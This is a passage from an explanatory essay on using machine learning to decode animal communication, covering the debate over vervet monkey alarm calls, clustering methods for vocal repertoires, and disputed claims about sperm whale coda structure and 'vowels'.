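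Owren and colleagues extend this to the vervet monkeys' alarm calls. Infant vervets give recognisable alarm calls with little practice, and their mistakes fall into sensible categories, with eagle calls given at falling leaves and leopard calls at warthogs. Yet at that age they don't know how to respond when another monkey calls, and may freeze, run to their mothers, or do something that makes them easier to catch. Children, by contrast, usually understand words before using them. On this account, fear produces the call, its harsh sound grabs attention, and listeners gradually learn which call goes with which predator, so the caller need not mean "leopard".

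Scientists who had worked on the vervets replied in *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication* (Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues, 2010), which defines information as a reduction in the receiver's uncertainty. A call that reliably goes with eagles lets a listener predict an eagle. They say this requires no comparison with language, and they accuse their critics of attacking a straw man.

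Seyfarth and colleagues also argue from evolution. If listeners gained nothing on average from responding to a signal, natural selection would favour those that ignored it, and callers would then have no reason to produce it. Owren and colleagues reply that a frog can't easily evolve deafness to a chuck if she needs the same ear for other purposes, and that a call that is easy to hear and locate may help her find a mate even if it reveals nothing about his quality. The evolutionary argument shows that responding must benefit listeners on average, which is less than Seyfarth and colleagues need to show.

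Their evidence from behaviour is stronger. Vervets on the ground that hear an eagle call look up or run into a bush. Those in a tree may climb down and hide, and those already in a bush typically do nothing. The sound is the same each time, so it can't determine the response by itself. Diana monkeys, which live in West African forests, normally give their own leopard alarm when they hear a leopard growl, but not if they have just heard another Diana monkey's leopard alarm from the same area. If they have just heard an eagle alarm instead, they respond to the growl as usual. A leopard's growl sounds nothing like a monkey's leopard alarm, so the monkeys seem to treat both as signs of a leopard.

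This is good evidence against the view that calls work only by their direct effect on a listener's nerves. It is much weaker evidence against the 2010 version of the influence account, which accepts that listeners can learn what each call goes with and use that knowledge intelligently. By then the two sides agreed that calls correlate with events and that listeners can use the correlation, but they still disagreed about whether "information" explains the behaviour or merely labels it.

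Scarantino proposes keeping both ideas. Smoke means fire because the two reliably go together, and no one has to intend the message. An alarm call could mean "leopard" in the same way, even if pure fear produces it, provided that leopards cause a particular kind of fear. He defends two older criteria for saying that a call refers to something: the thing must reliably elicit the call, and the call alone must reliably lead listeners to respond in a way that suits the thing. Good field notes could establish the first criterion, but testing the second requires listeners to hear the call when the thing is absent.

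### What would count as a successful decoding

Suppose a program reports that three barks mean "hawk" in the invented squirrel colony. Seyfarth and colleagues would want to know whether three barks predict hawks and whether listeners gain that information. A test like the one on Diana monkeys would help. The translation would look right if squirrels took less notice of a hawk's scream when they had just heard three barks from the same direction, but not when they had heard two.

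Owren and colleagues would be more interested in which features of three barks make a listener crouch. They would vary the number, loudness and abruptness of the barks, and ask how young squirrels come to respond and what the caller gains. They would count a complete answer as a success even if it didn't translate the barks into English, and would treat "hawk" as a convenient name for the result.

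Without such tests, a fluent translator would satisfy neither side. The influence account also creates a special difficulty for signals like the chuck, because unsupervised translation has to give every utterance some English text. Even the mermaid imagined by Goldwasser and colleagues might have to write "(a sound that female frogs like)", which describes the chuck's effect instead of translating it.

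### Animal Language Processing

The Earth Species Project agrees with the ethologists that playback experiments are vital for connecting a model's predictions to real behaviour, but disagrees about where the hypotheses should come from. In the traditional approach, a biologist studies one species for years, decides what its call types are, and tests an idea about them. The Earth Species Project calls this approach "hypothesis-limited" because researchers can find only what they thought to look for.

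The alternative is Animal Language Processing, a name that researcher Masato Hagiwara introduced in 2024. Models first search large collections of recordings for candidate structure, such as places to divide a stream of sound, groups of similar calls, or gradual variation across a whole repertoire. Biologists then interpret the candidates and test them with established methods, including playback. The data can include movement and surroundings as well as sound, which partly addresses Yovel's concern about missing channels.

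The programme's proponents look for regularities of any kind. Despite the programme's name, they do not assume that animals have language, that calls combine into larger meanings as words do, or that phrases nest inside other phrases. They also want methods that work across species, hoping that what a model learns from birds and bats will help with whales. Nautilus describes one result, a model called NatureLM-audio that was trained on sounds from many kinds of animal. It can identify thousands of species and some call types and life stages, but it cannot translate a conversation between crows. Katie Zacarian, the organisation's chief executive, compares such tools to a microscope and does not expect a universal translator.

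The dolphin researchers in Sarasota Bay also started with recordings and then moved to experiments. According to Pilcher, they went through more than a thousand hours of sound and found that about half the whistles of free-swimming dolphins were not signature whistles, the individual calls that work somewhat like names. Among the non-signature whistles, they identified 20 types that several dolphins shared. They played whistles back only after this analysis, to find out what the whistles were for.

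A model may propose candidates faster than people can test them. Suppose it finds 50 groups of calls and researchers compare each with ten contexts, making 500 comparisons. Even if none of the groups were related to any of the contexts, about 25 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance. Stricter statistics and fresh recordings can remove most of these, but someone still has to test the rest in the field. The Earth Species Project's approach could therefore produce many more hypotheses without increasing the number of experiments available to test them.

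Some human bias remains, because although a model can group calls without being told about feeding or mating, biologists decide which groups look worth testing and what would count as a response.

### The case against waiting for experiments

Paradise and colleagues object to the cost and harm of experiments, and also conclude that interaction may be neither necessary nor efficient in the early stages of learning to translate. Others share the concern about harm. Rutz and colleagues ask when it is acceptable to start a conversation with a wild animal, and the Earth Species Project warns that people could use the same tools to manipulate wildlife for tourism or fishing.

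Experiments are also limited to questions that somebody has thought to ask. If nobody suspects that the pause between two barks matters, nobody will play the squirrels barks with a longer pause. A translator that learned from every recording might pick up the pause without anyone suggesting it. Goldwasser and colleagues build their theory for this kind of analyst, who learns from what the animals already communicate to one another, without communicating with them.

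This is a good argument for starting with recordings. It is weaker as an argument for stopping there. Recordings have blind spots of their own, since someone chose where to put the microphone and whether to note who was listening. And once the translator has revealed that the pause might matter, a playback can test it like any other hypothesis. The Earth Species Project's programme rests on this division of labour, and even Paradise and colleagues leave room for experiments on fine distinctions. The real disagreement is over how much confidence a translation deserves before anyone has tried it on the animals, and that depends on several matters of fact:

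- Whether the units that models find in recordings are the ones that the animals themselves tell apart.
- Whether sperm whale codas have enough structure to support the rich, connected exchanges that unsupervised translation needs.
- Whether statistical patterns like those of human language are evidence of language, or also appear in signals that work quite differently.
- Whether the signals of different species have enough in common for a model trained on many of them, or on human speech, to help with a new one.
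- Whether animals use the information about caller, addressee and context that a program can extract from their calls.
- Whether an animal's response to a playback can reveal what a signal means to it, or only that the signal has an effect.
- Whether animals communicate about enough of the same things as people for plausible English to be a guide to the correct translation.

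## Whether machines find the units that animals use

Unsupervised translation needs a transcript divided into the right units. A program can merge calls that the animals tell apart, or it can split one call into five, so that the translator has five words to learn instead of one and needs more recordings. Programs can now divide and sort calls without a preset list of call types, but every step relies on an assumption about what matters to the animals.

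### From a recording to a set of clusters

The program first has to find the animal sounds. For the dolphin collection from the Gulf of Aqaba, Mustun and colleagues trained a neural network on nearly 60,000 short clips, half with whistles and half without. On new clips, it found 98% of those with whistles, and 96.5% of the clips it flagged contained one. But people chose the training examples, so a dolphin sound that doesn't resemble a known whistle may never reach the later steps.

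The next step is to cut the sound into segments, usually at the silences. Proudfoot, Brons and colleagues (2026), in *The complex, graded vocal repertoire of the social Rüppell's vulture*, treated any silence of at least 0.2 seconds as the end of a call, which assumes that such a pause separates calls for the vultures. Cutting at silences can mislead. Goffinet, Brudner and colleagues (2021), in *Low-dimensional learned feature spaces quantify individual and group differences in vocal repertoires*, describe a young zebra finch that learned its song from an adult but ran two of the adult's syllables, A and B, together. The fused AB looked like a poor copy of both when the researchers compared the songs syllable by syllable, but when they ignored syllable boundaries and compared 60-millisecond slices, the copy was close throughout.

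The analyst then has to turn each segment into a list of numbers, either by measuring a few properties, such as duration and pitch, or by using the brightness of every point in a spectrogram, the picture of pitch against time. Measurements leave out whatever the analyst didn't think to measure. Sainburg, Thielk and Gentner (2020) point out in *Finding, visualizing, and quantifying latent structure across diverse animal vocal repertoires* that two calls of identical shape may look unrelated in spectrograms if one is a quarter of an octave higher, although a listener might treat them as the same call.

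Goffinet and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a variant of the autoencoder that Best and colleagues use, to reduce the picture of each syllable to a list of 32 numbers. The compressing network gives each syllable a small range of possible lists instead of a single one, and the rebuilding network has to recover the syllable from any list in that range. Nearby lists therefore have to represent similar sounds, and moving gradually from one list to another changes the syllable gradually. The network used only five to seven of the 32 numbers. Training rewards accurate rebuilding of the picture, so a feature that fills much of the picture will influence the list even if no animal attends to it.

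To see whether the calls form groups, researchers often flatten these lists into a two-dimensional map using UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). As Sainburg and colleagues explain, the program links each call to a set number of its nearest neighbours and gives closer pairs stronger links. It then plots each call as a dot and moves the dots until closeness on the map matches the strength of the links as well as possible. The map keeps similar calls close together, but the distance between two far-apart groups means little. The analyst chooses how many neighbours to link, how tightly dots may pack together, and how to measure the distance between two calls.

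Finally, a clustering program divides the calls into groups. K-means requires the number of groups in advance and assigns each call to the group whose centre is nearest. HDBSCAN forms groups from dense regions separated by sparse ones, so it determines the number itself and leaves outlying calls unassigned. In *A first vocal repertoire characterization of long-finned pilot whales (Globicephala melas)* (2024), HDBSCAN produced 35 clusters and left 181 calls unassigned, most of them faint or overlapping. The researchers then looked at and listened to every cluster, splitting some and merging others, so the final repertoire depended partly on their judgement.

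### Two types or four

Suppose the researcher in the invented squirrel colony records eight barks lasting 100, 110, 140, 150, 300, 310, 340 and 350 milliseconds. She orders them from shortest to longest and starts a new type whenever a bark is longer than the one before it by more than some limit.

| Largest step allowed within a type | Resulting types (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 100–110, 140–150, 300–310, 340–350 |
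| 50 milliseconds | 100–150, 300–350 |
| 200 milliseconds | 100–350 |

A researcher can sort the same squirrel barks into four types, two or one, depending on the length limit she chooses. She can't tell from the recordings which limit the squirrels would use, or whether they notice length at all.

Researchers measure how well two sortings agree with the adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs of calls. Eight barks make 28 pairs. Sorting them into two types puts 12 pairs together, while sorting them into four puts 4 pairs together, all of which are also together under the first sorting. If the groups kept their sizes but their members were random, the sortings would share 12 × 4 ÷ 28 pairs on average, or about 1.71. The index subtracts this from the number they actually share, and divides by the result of doing the same to the average of 12 and 4:

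(4 − 1.71) ÷ (8 − 1.71) ≈ 0.36

Identical sortings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. These two sortings score only 0.36, even though each of the four types in one falls entirely within one of the two groups in the other.

Dolphin whistles happened to give the same score. In *Dolph2Vec*, Semenzin, Mustun and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on dolphin recordings and clustered its embeddings of six whistle types. The clusters matched the experts' types with an index of 0.36, compared with 0.30 and 0.20 for two models trained on many species. The index alone can't show whether a program has subdivided the experts' types neatly or mixed them up, so researchers also report homogeneity, which is high when each cluster contains only one labelled type, and completeness, which is high when each labelled type stays in one cluster. If two types of bark were the right answer, the four-type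 sorting would score 1 for homogeneity and 0.5 for completeness.

Embeddings with a low index can still contain the information needed to tell whistle types apart. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the same dolphin embeddings identified the right whistle type 82% of the time, against 17% by chance. The experts' labels also depended partly on a machine. A clustering program first sorted the whistles by comparing how their pitch rises and falls, and the experts then corrected the results.

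### Separate syllables and continuous squeaks

In an early and influential comparison, Sainburg and colleagues applied UMAP to collections of recordings from 29 species. Syllables of zebra finches and Bengalese finches formed separate clusters, the ultrasonic calls of mice formed a single mass, and gibbon syllables fell in between. Overall, songbird vocalizations were more clustered than those of mammals. Part of this difference may be due to recording conditions, since some recordings came from single animals in soundproofed chambers and others from wild groups.

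The result for mice was awkward because many researchers had sorted mouse calls into types, and some had modeled the order in which the types occur. Goffinet and colleagues therefore tested it in several ways, using 17,400 calls from one mouse and 14,270 syllables from one zebra finch. When they fitted clusters to separate subsets of the finch's syllables, they got almost exactly the same six types each time. The mouse's clusters were much less consistent when there were more than two. They could also connect very different mouse calls through a chain of real calls, each slightly different from the last, but couldn't do this for the finch. The mouse calls were more clustered than random points with a similar spread, but closer to those points than to birdsong. Goffinet and colleagues acknowledge that other strains of mice may have distinct types, and that in a large enough collection, rare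 in-between calls could fill real gaps.

Biologists call a repertoire discrete if its call types are clearly separate and graded if they blend into one another. More recent work has found species with both kinds of call. Proudfoot and colleagues recorded 2,500 calls from 35 captive vultures and used fuzzy clustering, which lets a call belong partly to several clusters. Each call gets membership scores that add up to 1. A call with 0.8 in one cluster and 0.1 in the next is a clear example of the first, while a call with 0.45 and 0.40 lies near a border. Of the 16 call types the researchers had named by ear and eye, five came out as discrete, six as graded and five as intermediate. Over 99% of the begging calls of chicks and juveniles fell into one cluster, but metallic groans were spread over three. The researchers advise treating the clusters as regions of similar sound in a continuous space.

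Greylag geese also have a mixed repertoire. In *Investigating the structure of the greylag goose vocal repertoire*, Gies, Lesigang and colleagues (2026) found that the distance call, which geese use when they can't see each other, was clearly separate from the others, while contact, recruitment and triumph calls overlapped. One explanation is that geese in view of each other can use posture and setting to identify a call, whereas geese out of sight have only the sound.

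### How the number of types depends on the analyst

The goose study is also the clearest evidence of how much the number of call types found depends on the method. Gies and colleagues used 6,651 calls that people had sorted into six types, taking the geese's behaviour into account. They represented the calls in four ways, grouped them with three clustering programs, and repeated this with samples of different sizes. The number of types they found ranged from 2 to 33. With spectrograms, two of the programs found about three types on average and the third found about four. With a different summary of the sound spectrum, HDBSCAN, one of the three programs, found 14 on average.

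Gies and colleagues note that the average count over all runs, 5.3, is in line with the six human labels. This is weak support, since the median was three and averaging such scattered counts would tell us little about a species whose calls nobody had labelled. They also note that the high counts often came from subdividing broader groups, as with the four types of bark, so the differences in counts overstate how much the methods disagreed about the calls.

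The best match with the human labels, an adjusted Rand index of 0.85, came from clustering the full collection with HDBSCAN, using 23 acoustic measurements. An analyst starting on an unknown species couldn't have known to pick that combination. Measurements worked best here, but Sainburg and colleagues had found that the syllables of a songbird, Cassin's vireo, separated much better as spectrograms. Gies and colleagues suspect that measurements suit noisy calls and spectrograms suit tonal ones.

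Researchers often use what they already know to choose or overrule the number of call types. In *An updated vocal repertoire of wild adult bonobos (Pan paniscus)* (2025), a program sorted the calls into two types. The researchers rejected this result because earlier work had found more types, and they blamed a small dataset and calls that grade into one another. In *Unsupervised discovery of family specific vocal usage in the Mongolian gerbil* (2024), the choice of 70 clusters was based partly on fit to the data and partly on the number of call types already known in gerbils. Proudfoot and colleagues chose nine clusters for the vultures because nine scored well across a range of settings, although 17 scored highest at one of them. These decisions are sensible, but they mean that the programs didn't discover the number of types by themselves.

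The choice of encoder, the model that turns sounds into embeddings, can matter even more. Chen and Yang (2025), in *No Free Lunch from Audio Pretraining in Bioacoustics*, compared eleven models on ten collections, scoring the match between clusters and labels from 0 to 1. For fruit bat calls labelled by caller, an untrained network scored 0.05. A model trained on animal sounds scored 0.22 when used unchanged and 0.65 after further training on the bat calls. The best model scored 0.83. The further training used the labels, so the high scores show that a network can learn a sorting that people give it, but not that the calls fall into those groups on their own. In noisy recordings, sounds from other species also formed clusters, which an analyst could mistake for extra call types.

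### Looking for units in human speech

Researchers can check the units a model finds in human speech, because linguists know which phonemes, the consonants and vowels that distinguish words, a language uses. *DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026) gave models ten hours of speech in a language they had never encountered and had them divide it into 256 kinds of unit. It then used correct transcripts to match each unit with the phoneme it most often accompanied. Even with this help, the best model's error rate averaged about 62% across six test languages, ranging from 41% for Basque to 96% for Mandarin.

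The error rate counts wrong, missing and extra phonemes as a share of the true number, so it can exceed 100%. In a harder version of the test, where the models had the correct number of phonemes and each unit had to match a different one, the best average was 120%. Extra phonemes were the most common mistake, because the models tended to split one phoneme into several units. Poli and colleagues fix the number of units because a model that gave every instant of sound its own unit would match the transcript perfectly without discovering anything.

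A poor transcript can still contain useful information, and Poli and colleagues found that the units did correlate with phonemes. Transcripts of animal calls can also be useful. In *Towards Leveraging Sequential Structure in Animal Vocalizations*, Sarkar and Magimai.-Doss (2025) turned marmoset and dog calls into strings of 50 kinds of unit. The strings identified the type of call better than chance, but 26% to 39% less accurately than the original embeddings did. Part of this loss may come from using a different classifier for the strings. Semenzin and colleagues found that the units their dolphin model had learned removed 28% of the uncertainty about whistle type, against 17% for an untrained copy of the model. They suspect that these units correspond to pieces of whistles. If so, the units should match whole whistles poorly, but nobody knows whether dolphins attend to the pieces.

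### Why a stable cluster may not be a category for the animal

Stability helps to rule out clusters that are accidents of sampling, and researchers often treat it as a sign that clusters are real. But it shows only that a pattern is in the recordings, and the squirrels may still ignore that pattern. Both ways of sorting their barks could be perfectly stable. If the researcher recorded a thousand more barks with the same eight lengths, a limit of 20 milliseconds would give four types every time and a limit of 50 would give two.

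A cluster can also reflect something other than call type. When Sainburg and colleagues mapped macaque coos, which are all one type of call, the coos grouped by caller. A macaque may well hear these as the same call in different voices, just as we recognise a word whoever says it.

Conversely, animals may hear categories where the map shows none. When Sainburg and colleagues mapped English consonants, the sounds tended to occupy different regions but blended smoothly into one another, although English speakers hear them as distinct. Goffinet and colleagues cite swamp sparrows, whose brains and behaviour respond to changes in syllable length as if the lengths fell into categories. The team's measurements of mouse calls therefore can't rule out that mice divide their continuum of calls into types, though the team sees no evidence of this so far.

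A description can be useful without matching what the animals perceive. Goffinet and colleagues could tell two strains of mice apart by their calls, and could measure how well young finches had copied their tutors, without settling what either species hears. Machine clusters can also improve on human labels. In Bengalese finches, Sainburg and colleagues found that HDBSCAN split some hand-labelled syllables into several clusters, and that the birds tended to sing different syllables before and after each cluster. In 13 of 15 birds, the clusters predicted the sequence of hand labels better than the hand labels themselves did, so the finches' singing follows distinctions that the human experts had missed.

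This reply works well for monitoring animals or studying how they produce song. It helps a translator less, because a translator needs to know which differences listeners act on. A singer might produce two versions of a syllable that no listener notices, because its muscles move differently after different notes. People do this all the time. Sainburg and colleagues show that the "t" in "take" and the "t" in "talk" diverge as the speaker moves towards the vowel, but English speakers treat them as the same sound.

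Observing behaviour can narrow down which clusters might be real units. Proudfoot and colleagues found that vultures gave one type of call only while mating, which makes it a better candidate than a cluster with no link to any context. But a link to context shows only that the call carries information. To find out whether listeners treat a cluster as a unit, researchers have to test the animals. They can train them to sort calls, as Elie did with zebra finches, or change a sound in small, equal steps and see which steps the animals notice. A variational autoencoder can generate the in-between sounds.

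The squirrel researcher could play barks of 110, 120, 130 and 140 milliseconds. If the squirrels have four types, with a boundary midway between the two shortest, they should notice the step from 120 to 130 more readily than the steps on either side. If they have only two types, no step in this range should stand out, but a step somewhere between 150 and 300 should. If no step stands out anywhere, length may still matter to them, but they don't divide it into types.

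## The disputed structure of sperm whale codas

Sperm whale codas are made of short clicks separated by silence, so researchers can time the clicks precisely. For decades they have sorted codas into types by this timing. Recent studies have found further differences between codas of the same type, and biologists disagree about whether the whales control those differences or even notice them.

### Clicks, intervals and clans

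A coda contains between 3 and 40 clicks and usually lasts less than two seconds. The time from one click to the next is called the inter-click interval, so a coda of five clicks has four intervals. Biologists name coda types after the number and spacing of the clicks. A 5R1 coda has five regularly spaced clicks, and a 5R2 coda has the same pattern but lasts longer. A 1+1+3 coda has two separate clicks followed by three in quick succession.

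Female and young sperm whales live in family units. As Quintanilha, Virnelli and Zhang (2026) explain in *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda*, these units belong to clans, each with its own dialect of codas. Whales from different clans can live in the same waters without mixing socially. Researchers have counted about 150 coda types worldwide and 21 in the Caribbean. The studies below all concern whales recorded off Dominica, mainly from a clan of about 400 in which 1+1+3 is among the most common codas.

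### The "phonetic alphabet"

Twenty-one fixed coda types seem few for animals that live in complicated societies and make decisions as a group. In 2024, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues, funded by Project CETI, examined what this list of types left out. They studied 8,719 codas from at least 60 whales and described each by its rhythm, tempo, rubato and ornamentation. The invented codas below show how these four features differ.

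| Intervals between clicks (seconds) | Duration (seconds) | What differs from the first coda |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.90 | nothing (this is a 1+1+3 coda) |
| 0.225, 0.225, 0.225, 0.225 | 0.90 | rhythm |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.20 | tempo |
| 0.32, 0.32, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.96 | rubato |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.15, 0.15, 0.20 | 1.10 | ornamentation |

Rhythm is the pattern that remains after dividing each interval by the coda's total duration. The 0.90-second and 1.20-second versions of 1+1+3 have the same rhythm because their intervals take up the same fractions of the total: a third, a third, a sixth and a sixth. Sharma and colleagues used 18 rhythms from an earlier classification. Tempo is the coda's total duration, which clusters around five values.

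Rubato, a musical term for stretching or squeezing the beat, refers to smaller changes in duration within one of those clusters. Biologists had treated these changes as unexplained variation, but Sharma and colleagues found that they are gradual. A whale's successive codas differed in length by 0.05 seconds on average, while random pairs of the same type differed by 0.08 seconds. A whale that had just lengthened its coda also tended to lengthen the next one. When two whales clicked at the same time, their codas differed by 0.099 seconds, compared with 0.129 seconds for codas of the same type that didn't overlap.

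An ornament is an extra click at the end of a coda that otherwise matches its neighbours. About 4% of codas have one. Ornaments are more common at the beginning and end of a whale's sequence of codas. The odds that the other whale would join in, pause or stop were about one and a half times as high after a coda with an ornament as after one without.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that whales perceive these features and act on them. The evidence is suggestive but entirely correlational. Two whales that are resting or diving together might both slow their codas because of that shared activity, without either copying the other. An ornament might prompt the other whale to stop calling, or the ornament and the stop might both occur because the exchange is ending anyway.

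If each of the 18 rhythms could occur at each of the 5 tempos, with or without an ornament, and with rising, falling or steady duration, there would be 18 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 540 kinds of coda. Quintanilha and colleagues cite Sharma's work for at least 143 combinations that occur frequently, about seven times the number of traditional types but about a quarter of the 540. Only 22% of the pairings of rhythm and tempo occurred both with and without rubato and ornaments.

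Sharma and colleagues call their chart a "sperm whale phonetic alphabet", by analogy with the International Phonetic Alphabet, which arranges the sounds of human languages by features such as tongue position. The name can mislead because the chart classifies codas but doesn't show that whales spell anything with them.

They also estimate that a coda could carry up to twice as much information as the 21 types allow. Whales would reach this maximum only if they used every kind of coda equally often. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026) note in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference* that two coda types account for 65% of recordings. A coda could carry log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, if all 21 types were equally common, but at most about 3.1 bits if two types make up 65%.

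Goldwasser and colleagues prove guarantees about unsupervised translation, but even 143 different utterances would be far too few for those guarantees to be useful. A translator of whale communication would therefore have to work with long sequences of codas, and these sequences would have to mean more than a series of separate calls.

### Pushing a network beyond its training

Sharma and colleagues found their features by plotting codas and looking for patterns. Gašper Beguš, a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, and two colleagues wanted a neural network to suggest features that people might miss. They circulated their work in 2023 and published it in a journal in August 2026.

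Beguš and colleagues used a generative adversarial network. Its generator turns a list of numbers into sound, and its discriminator learns to distinguish those sounds from real recordings. Training makes the generator's sounds more realistic and the discriminator better at detecting them. In this version, five of the generator's 100 input numbers form a code, each set to 0 or 1 during training, and an additional network is trained to recover the code from the sound alone. The generator is therefore trained to produce realistic codas from which the code can be recovered. Because the code can hold so little information, the researchers expected the generator to use it for the most important differences between codas.

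The training set contained 2,209 codas of the five most common types, none with more than five clicks. After training, the researchers raised one number in the code at a time to as high as 12.5, keeping the other four at zero. Values far outside the training range exaggerate each number's effect, which makes it easier to see what the number controls. The researchers repeated this with 2,500 random settings of the remaining 95 inputs and measured the resulting sounds.

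One number mainly changed how many clicks there were. A second changed the clicks' average frequency, and a third changed how much the frequency varied from click to click. As the first number added clicks, it also made them closer together and more evenly spaced. Real codas with many clicks are spaced this way too, but the training set contained no such codas. This is good evidence that the network had learned something general about codas instead of memorising examples.

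The experiment by Beguš and colleagues is weaker evidence about what matters to whales because, as they say, it shows causes and effects inside the model, not in the animals. They add that similar networks trained on human speech have learned to tie their codes to whole words, so the method has worked where researchers had ground truth. But the generator can use any difference that the other networks can detect, including one due to the whale's depth or the position of the microphone. Researchers also have to choose which properties of the generated sounds to test, so the method can't reveal a property that nobody has thought to measure.

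### Coda "vowels"

The result about frequency led Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) to examine the sound of real clicks in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*. They cut out the silences and joined the clicks of each coda end to end. For their main measurements, they used only codas recorded by a tag on the whale that produced them, so that the distance to the hydrophone stayed roughly constant. They had recordings from 14 tagged whales and analysed 1,214 codas from ten of them.

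Some codas, which the researchers called a-codas, had a single strong frequency band below 10,000 hertz, at about 5,800 hertz. Others, which they called i-codas, had two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 hertz. The names refer to the vowels in "father" and "machine". A person changes one of these vowels into the other by moving the tongue, which changes the frequencies at which the mouth and throat resonate. Linguists call these frequencies formants.

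Sperm whales click by pushing air through their phonic lips, making them vibrate. Beguš and colleagues suggest that the distal air sac, next to these lips, acts like the human mouth and throat. They model it as a tube closed at both ends, whose lowest resonance is the speed of sound in air divided by twice the tube's length. Lengthening the tube from 2.2 to 2.7 centimetres would lower the resonance from about 7,800 to 6,400 hertz. A whale might therefore need to change the sac's shape by less than a centimetre for such a shift, though nobody has measured the sac in a whale producing codas.

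A 1+1+3 coda can be either an a-coda or an i-coda. In one exchange between a tagged whale called Pinchy and an untagged companion, most of the codas have the traditional label 1+1+3, but both whales switched between a-codas and i-codas. In some codas, the frequencies also rose or fell from one click to the next. The researchers called these diphthongs, after sounds such as the one in "boy".

The data are messier than Beguš's description of the coda system as "clean, razor-sharp, precise", quoted in National Geographic's *Sperm whale speech has human-like 'vowels'*. About 22% of codas contained at least one click of the other kind. The ten whales' codas also agree partly because the researchers excluded three other whales that had no recorded i-codas. Those three contributed only 53 codas in total, so they may have been able to produce i-codas but made none while tagged.

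The network singled out average frequency and its variation within a coda, but people found the two categories. It is therefore only partly fair for the researchers to say that the network predicted an unknown fact that people then confirmed. Earlier researchers had also noticed multiple frequency peaks in sperm whales' echolocation clicks, and had linked them mainly to depth.

*The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels*, published by Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues in April 2026, describes five further similarities to human speech. An earlier poster, *The phonology of sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) coda vowels*, was based on recordings from 15 tagged whales and gives some of the details.

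- The split between a and i depends on the coda type. The 1+1+3 codas are divided about evenly, but i-codas are less common in several other types, including 5R1 and 5R2.
- On average, a-codas last longer than i-codas, just as the vowel in "father" tends to last longer than the one in "machine".
- The i-codas come in a short and a long form. On the poster, this was clear in at least three of the four whales whose coda lengths the team compared.
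- Whales differ in their usual pace. An a-coda typically lasts 1.11 seconds for a whale called Atwood and 1.28 seconds for Pinchy.
- If the first or last click doesn't match the rest of its coda, it often matches the neighbouring coda. In human speech, a sound similarly takes on some of the character of the one before or after it, which linguists call coarticulation.

Several of these patterns could have simpler explanations. Individual whales could differ in pace without having anything like vowels. If a whale's posture or the amount of air in its sac affected the sound and changed gradually from one coda to the next, clicks at the edge of a coda would match the neighbouring coda. The link between coda type and vowel makes it less likely that whales combine timing and sound freely. The short and long i-codas are harder to explain in simpler terms, but we would need to see them in more than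 a few whales.

### Echoes inside the head

Marine biologists objected strongly to the first vowel paper. In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, Luke Rendell of the University of St Andrews, who has studied sperm whales for over 30 years, calls the comparison to vowels "completely nonsense". He says there is no evidence that whales respond to the difference between the supposed vowels. He also distrusts the recordings, because each sperm whale click is several pulses in quick succession, which can create ripples in a recording that look like separate frequency bands.

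We can check part of this objection with arithmetic. When a sound overlaps with a delayed copy of itself, the two reinforce each other at frequencies spaced 1/delay apart. Beguš and colleagues found an average of 3.1 milliseconds between the first two pulses of a click, which would produce ripples about 320 hertz apart. The two bands of an i-coda are about 2,800 hertz apart, which would require a delay of about 0.35 milliseconds. The researchers' click-by-click measurements also stopped 1.5 milliseconds after the click's peak, usually well before the second pulse. The second pulse therefore can't explain the two bands. An echo with the shorter delay could, if it travelled about half a metre further than the original sound, and a sperm whale's head is large enough for that.

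In January 2026, a blogger proposed an echo of this kind after reanalysing the published data. The two categories depended less than the blogger had expected on arbitrary settings, such as how strong a second peak must be before it counts. With more than half of the alternative settings, at least 90% of the peak counts stayed the same. The blogger concluded that the pattern was real but that the whales didn't control it. On this view, part of each click leaves the head directly while the rest first bounces off the air sac, and the two parts interfere.

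The blogger first argued that the clicks, which last at most 5 milliseconds, are too short for any known vertebrate muscle to reshape the sound. Commenters replied that a whale could set the shape of its air sac before one click and change it before the next. This reply seems right to me. In most codas, all the clicks are the same kind, so the whale would need to change the shape only between codas, which typically come about four seconds apart. Mixed codas would require changes within roughly a tenth or a fifth of a second, which is about as quickly as people move their tongues when they talk.

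The blogger also thought the mixed codas looked like a single fixed frequency with an unreliable by-product. One commenter argued the opposite, that the whale must be adjusting something if the clicks change so quickly from one to the next. The mixed codas fit both explanations, so they don't help us choose between them.

A better argument for the echo explanation is that the upper band of i-codas and the single band of a-codas both lie near 6,000 hertz, as we would expect if an i-coda were an a-coda with an extra band added by interference. The two bands match more closely in some whales than in others. Atwood's a-codas averaged 6,266 hertz and the upper band of her i-codas averaged 6,563 hertz. For another whale, TBB, the averages were 5,464 and 7,290 hertz.

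Even if the blogger is right about the echo, the whales might still control it. Another commenter compared this to throat singing, in which people learn to bring out particular overtones of their voices.

Depth is another possible cause. The main frequency tended to rise with depth, with a correlation of 0.59, so depth could account for about a third of the variation. Beguš and colleagues reply that this is unsurprising, because the air sac should shrink as a whale dives, and that whales produce both a- and i-codas at various depths. During one dive, the whale TBB produced a coda with falling frequencies and then one with rising frequencies while descending throughout. Something besides depth must therefore affect the frequencies, but it may not be the whale's choice.

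Stephanie King of the University of Bristol, also quoted in Science News, suspects that the pattern reflects how alert or relaxed a whale is. Shane Gero, a biologist at Project CETI and a co-author of the vowel papers, agrees that it might encode an emotional state. If so, the pattern could still carry information, as the squirrels' barks might if frightened squirrels barked longer. Denise Herzing of Florida Atlantic University thinks the pattern is worth exploring but objects to calling it a vowel, because people may conclude that whales have something like human language. She adds that removing the silences helps people hear the difference, but nobody knows whether whales hear it that way.

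Beguš told Science News that his team had found the same pattern in recordings other laboratories had made with different equipment, but hadn't yet published the result. If the result holds, a fault in the tags is an unlikely cause. An echo inside the whale would still be possible, because any hydrophone would pick it up.

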